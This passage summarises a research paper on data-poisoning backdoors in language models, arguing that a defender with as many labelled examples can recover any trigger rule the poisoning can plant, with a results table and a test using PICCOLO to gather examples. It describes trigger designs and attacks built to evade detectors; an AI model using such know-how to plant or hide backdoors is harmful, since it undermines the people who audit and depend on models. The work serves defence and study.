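Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions change the model directly or tamper with its random numbers. An attacker who can only mislabel training examples has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor. If training on 10,000 labelled examples makes a model follow the rule, that training is a way to learn it, so a defender with as many examples of their own can run the same training and recover the rule. If no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, training on poisoned labels can't make the model follow it either.

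Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under one rule, the backdoor activated if the number in a single secret position was at least 512. Under the other, it depended on a sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights, which is much harder to learn. The attacker's accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on triggers and on harmless inputs, so 50% is no better than chance:

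| Rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The last three rows are averages for published attacks designed to evade particular detectors. Once the defender had enough labelled examples, recovering these triggers was about as easy as planting them.

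Getting those examples is the difficult part, and the proof assumes that the defender has them. Kaneko also tried collecting them with PICCOLO, using its suspect words to create inputs and checking which ones set off the backdoor. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one phrase or a combination of two. For combinations of three to eight phrases, the defender usually needed about three times as many examples. With ten phrases, most attempts failed to recover the rule even with 10,000 examples.
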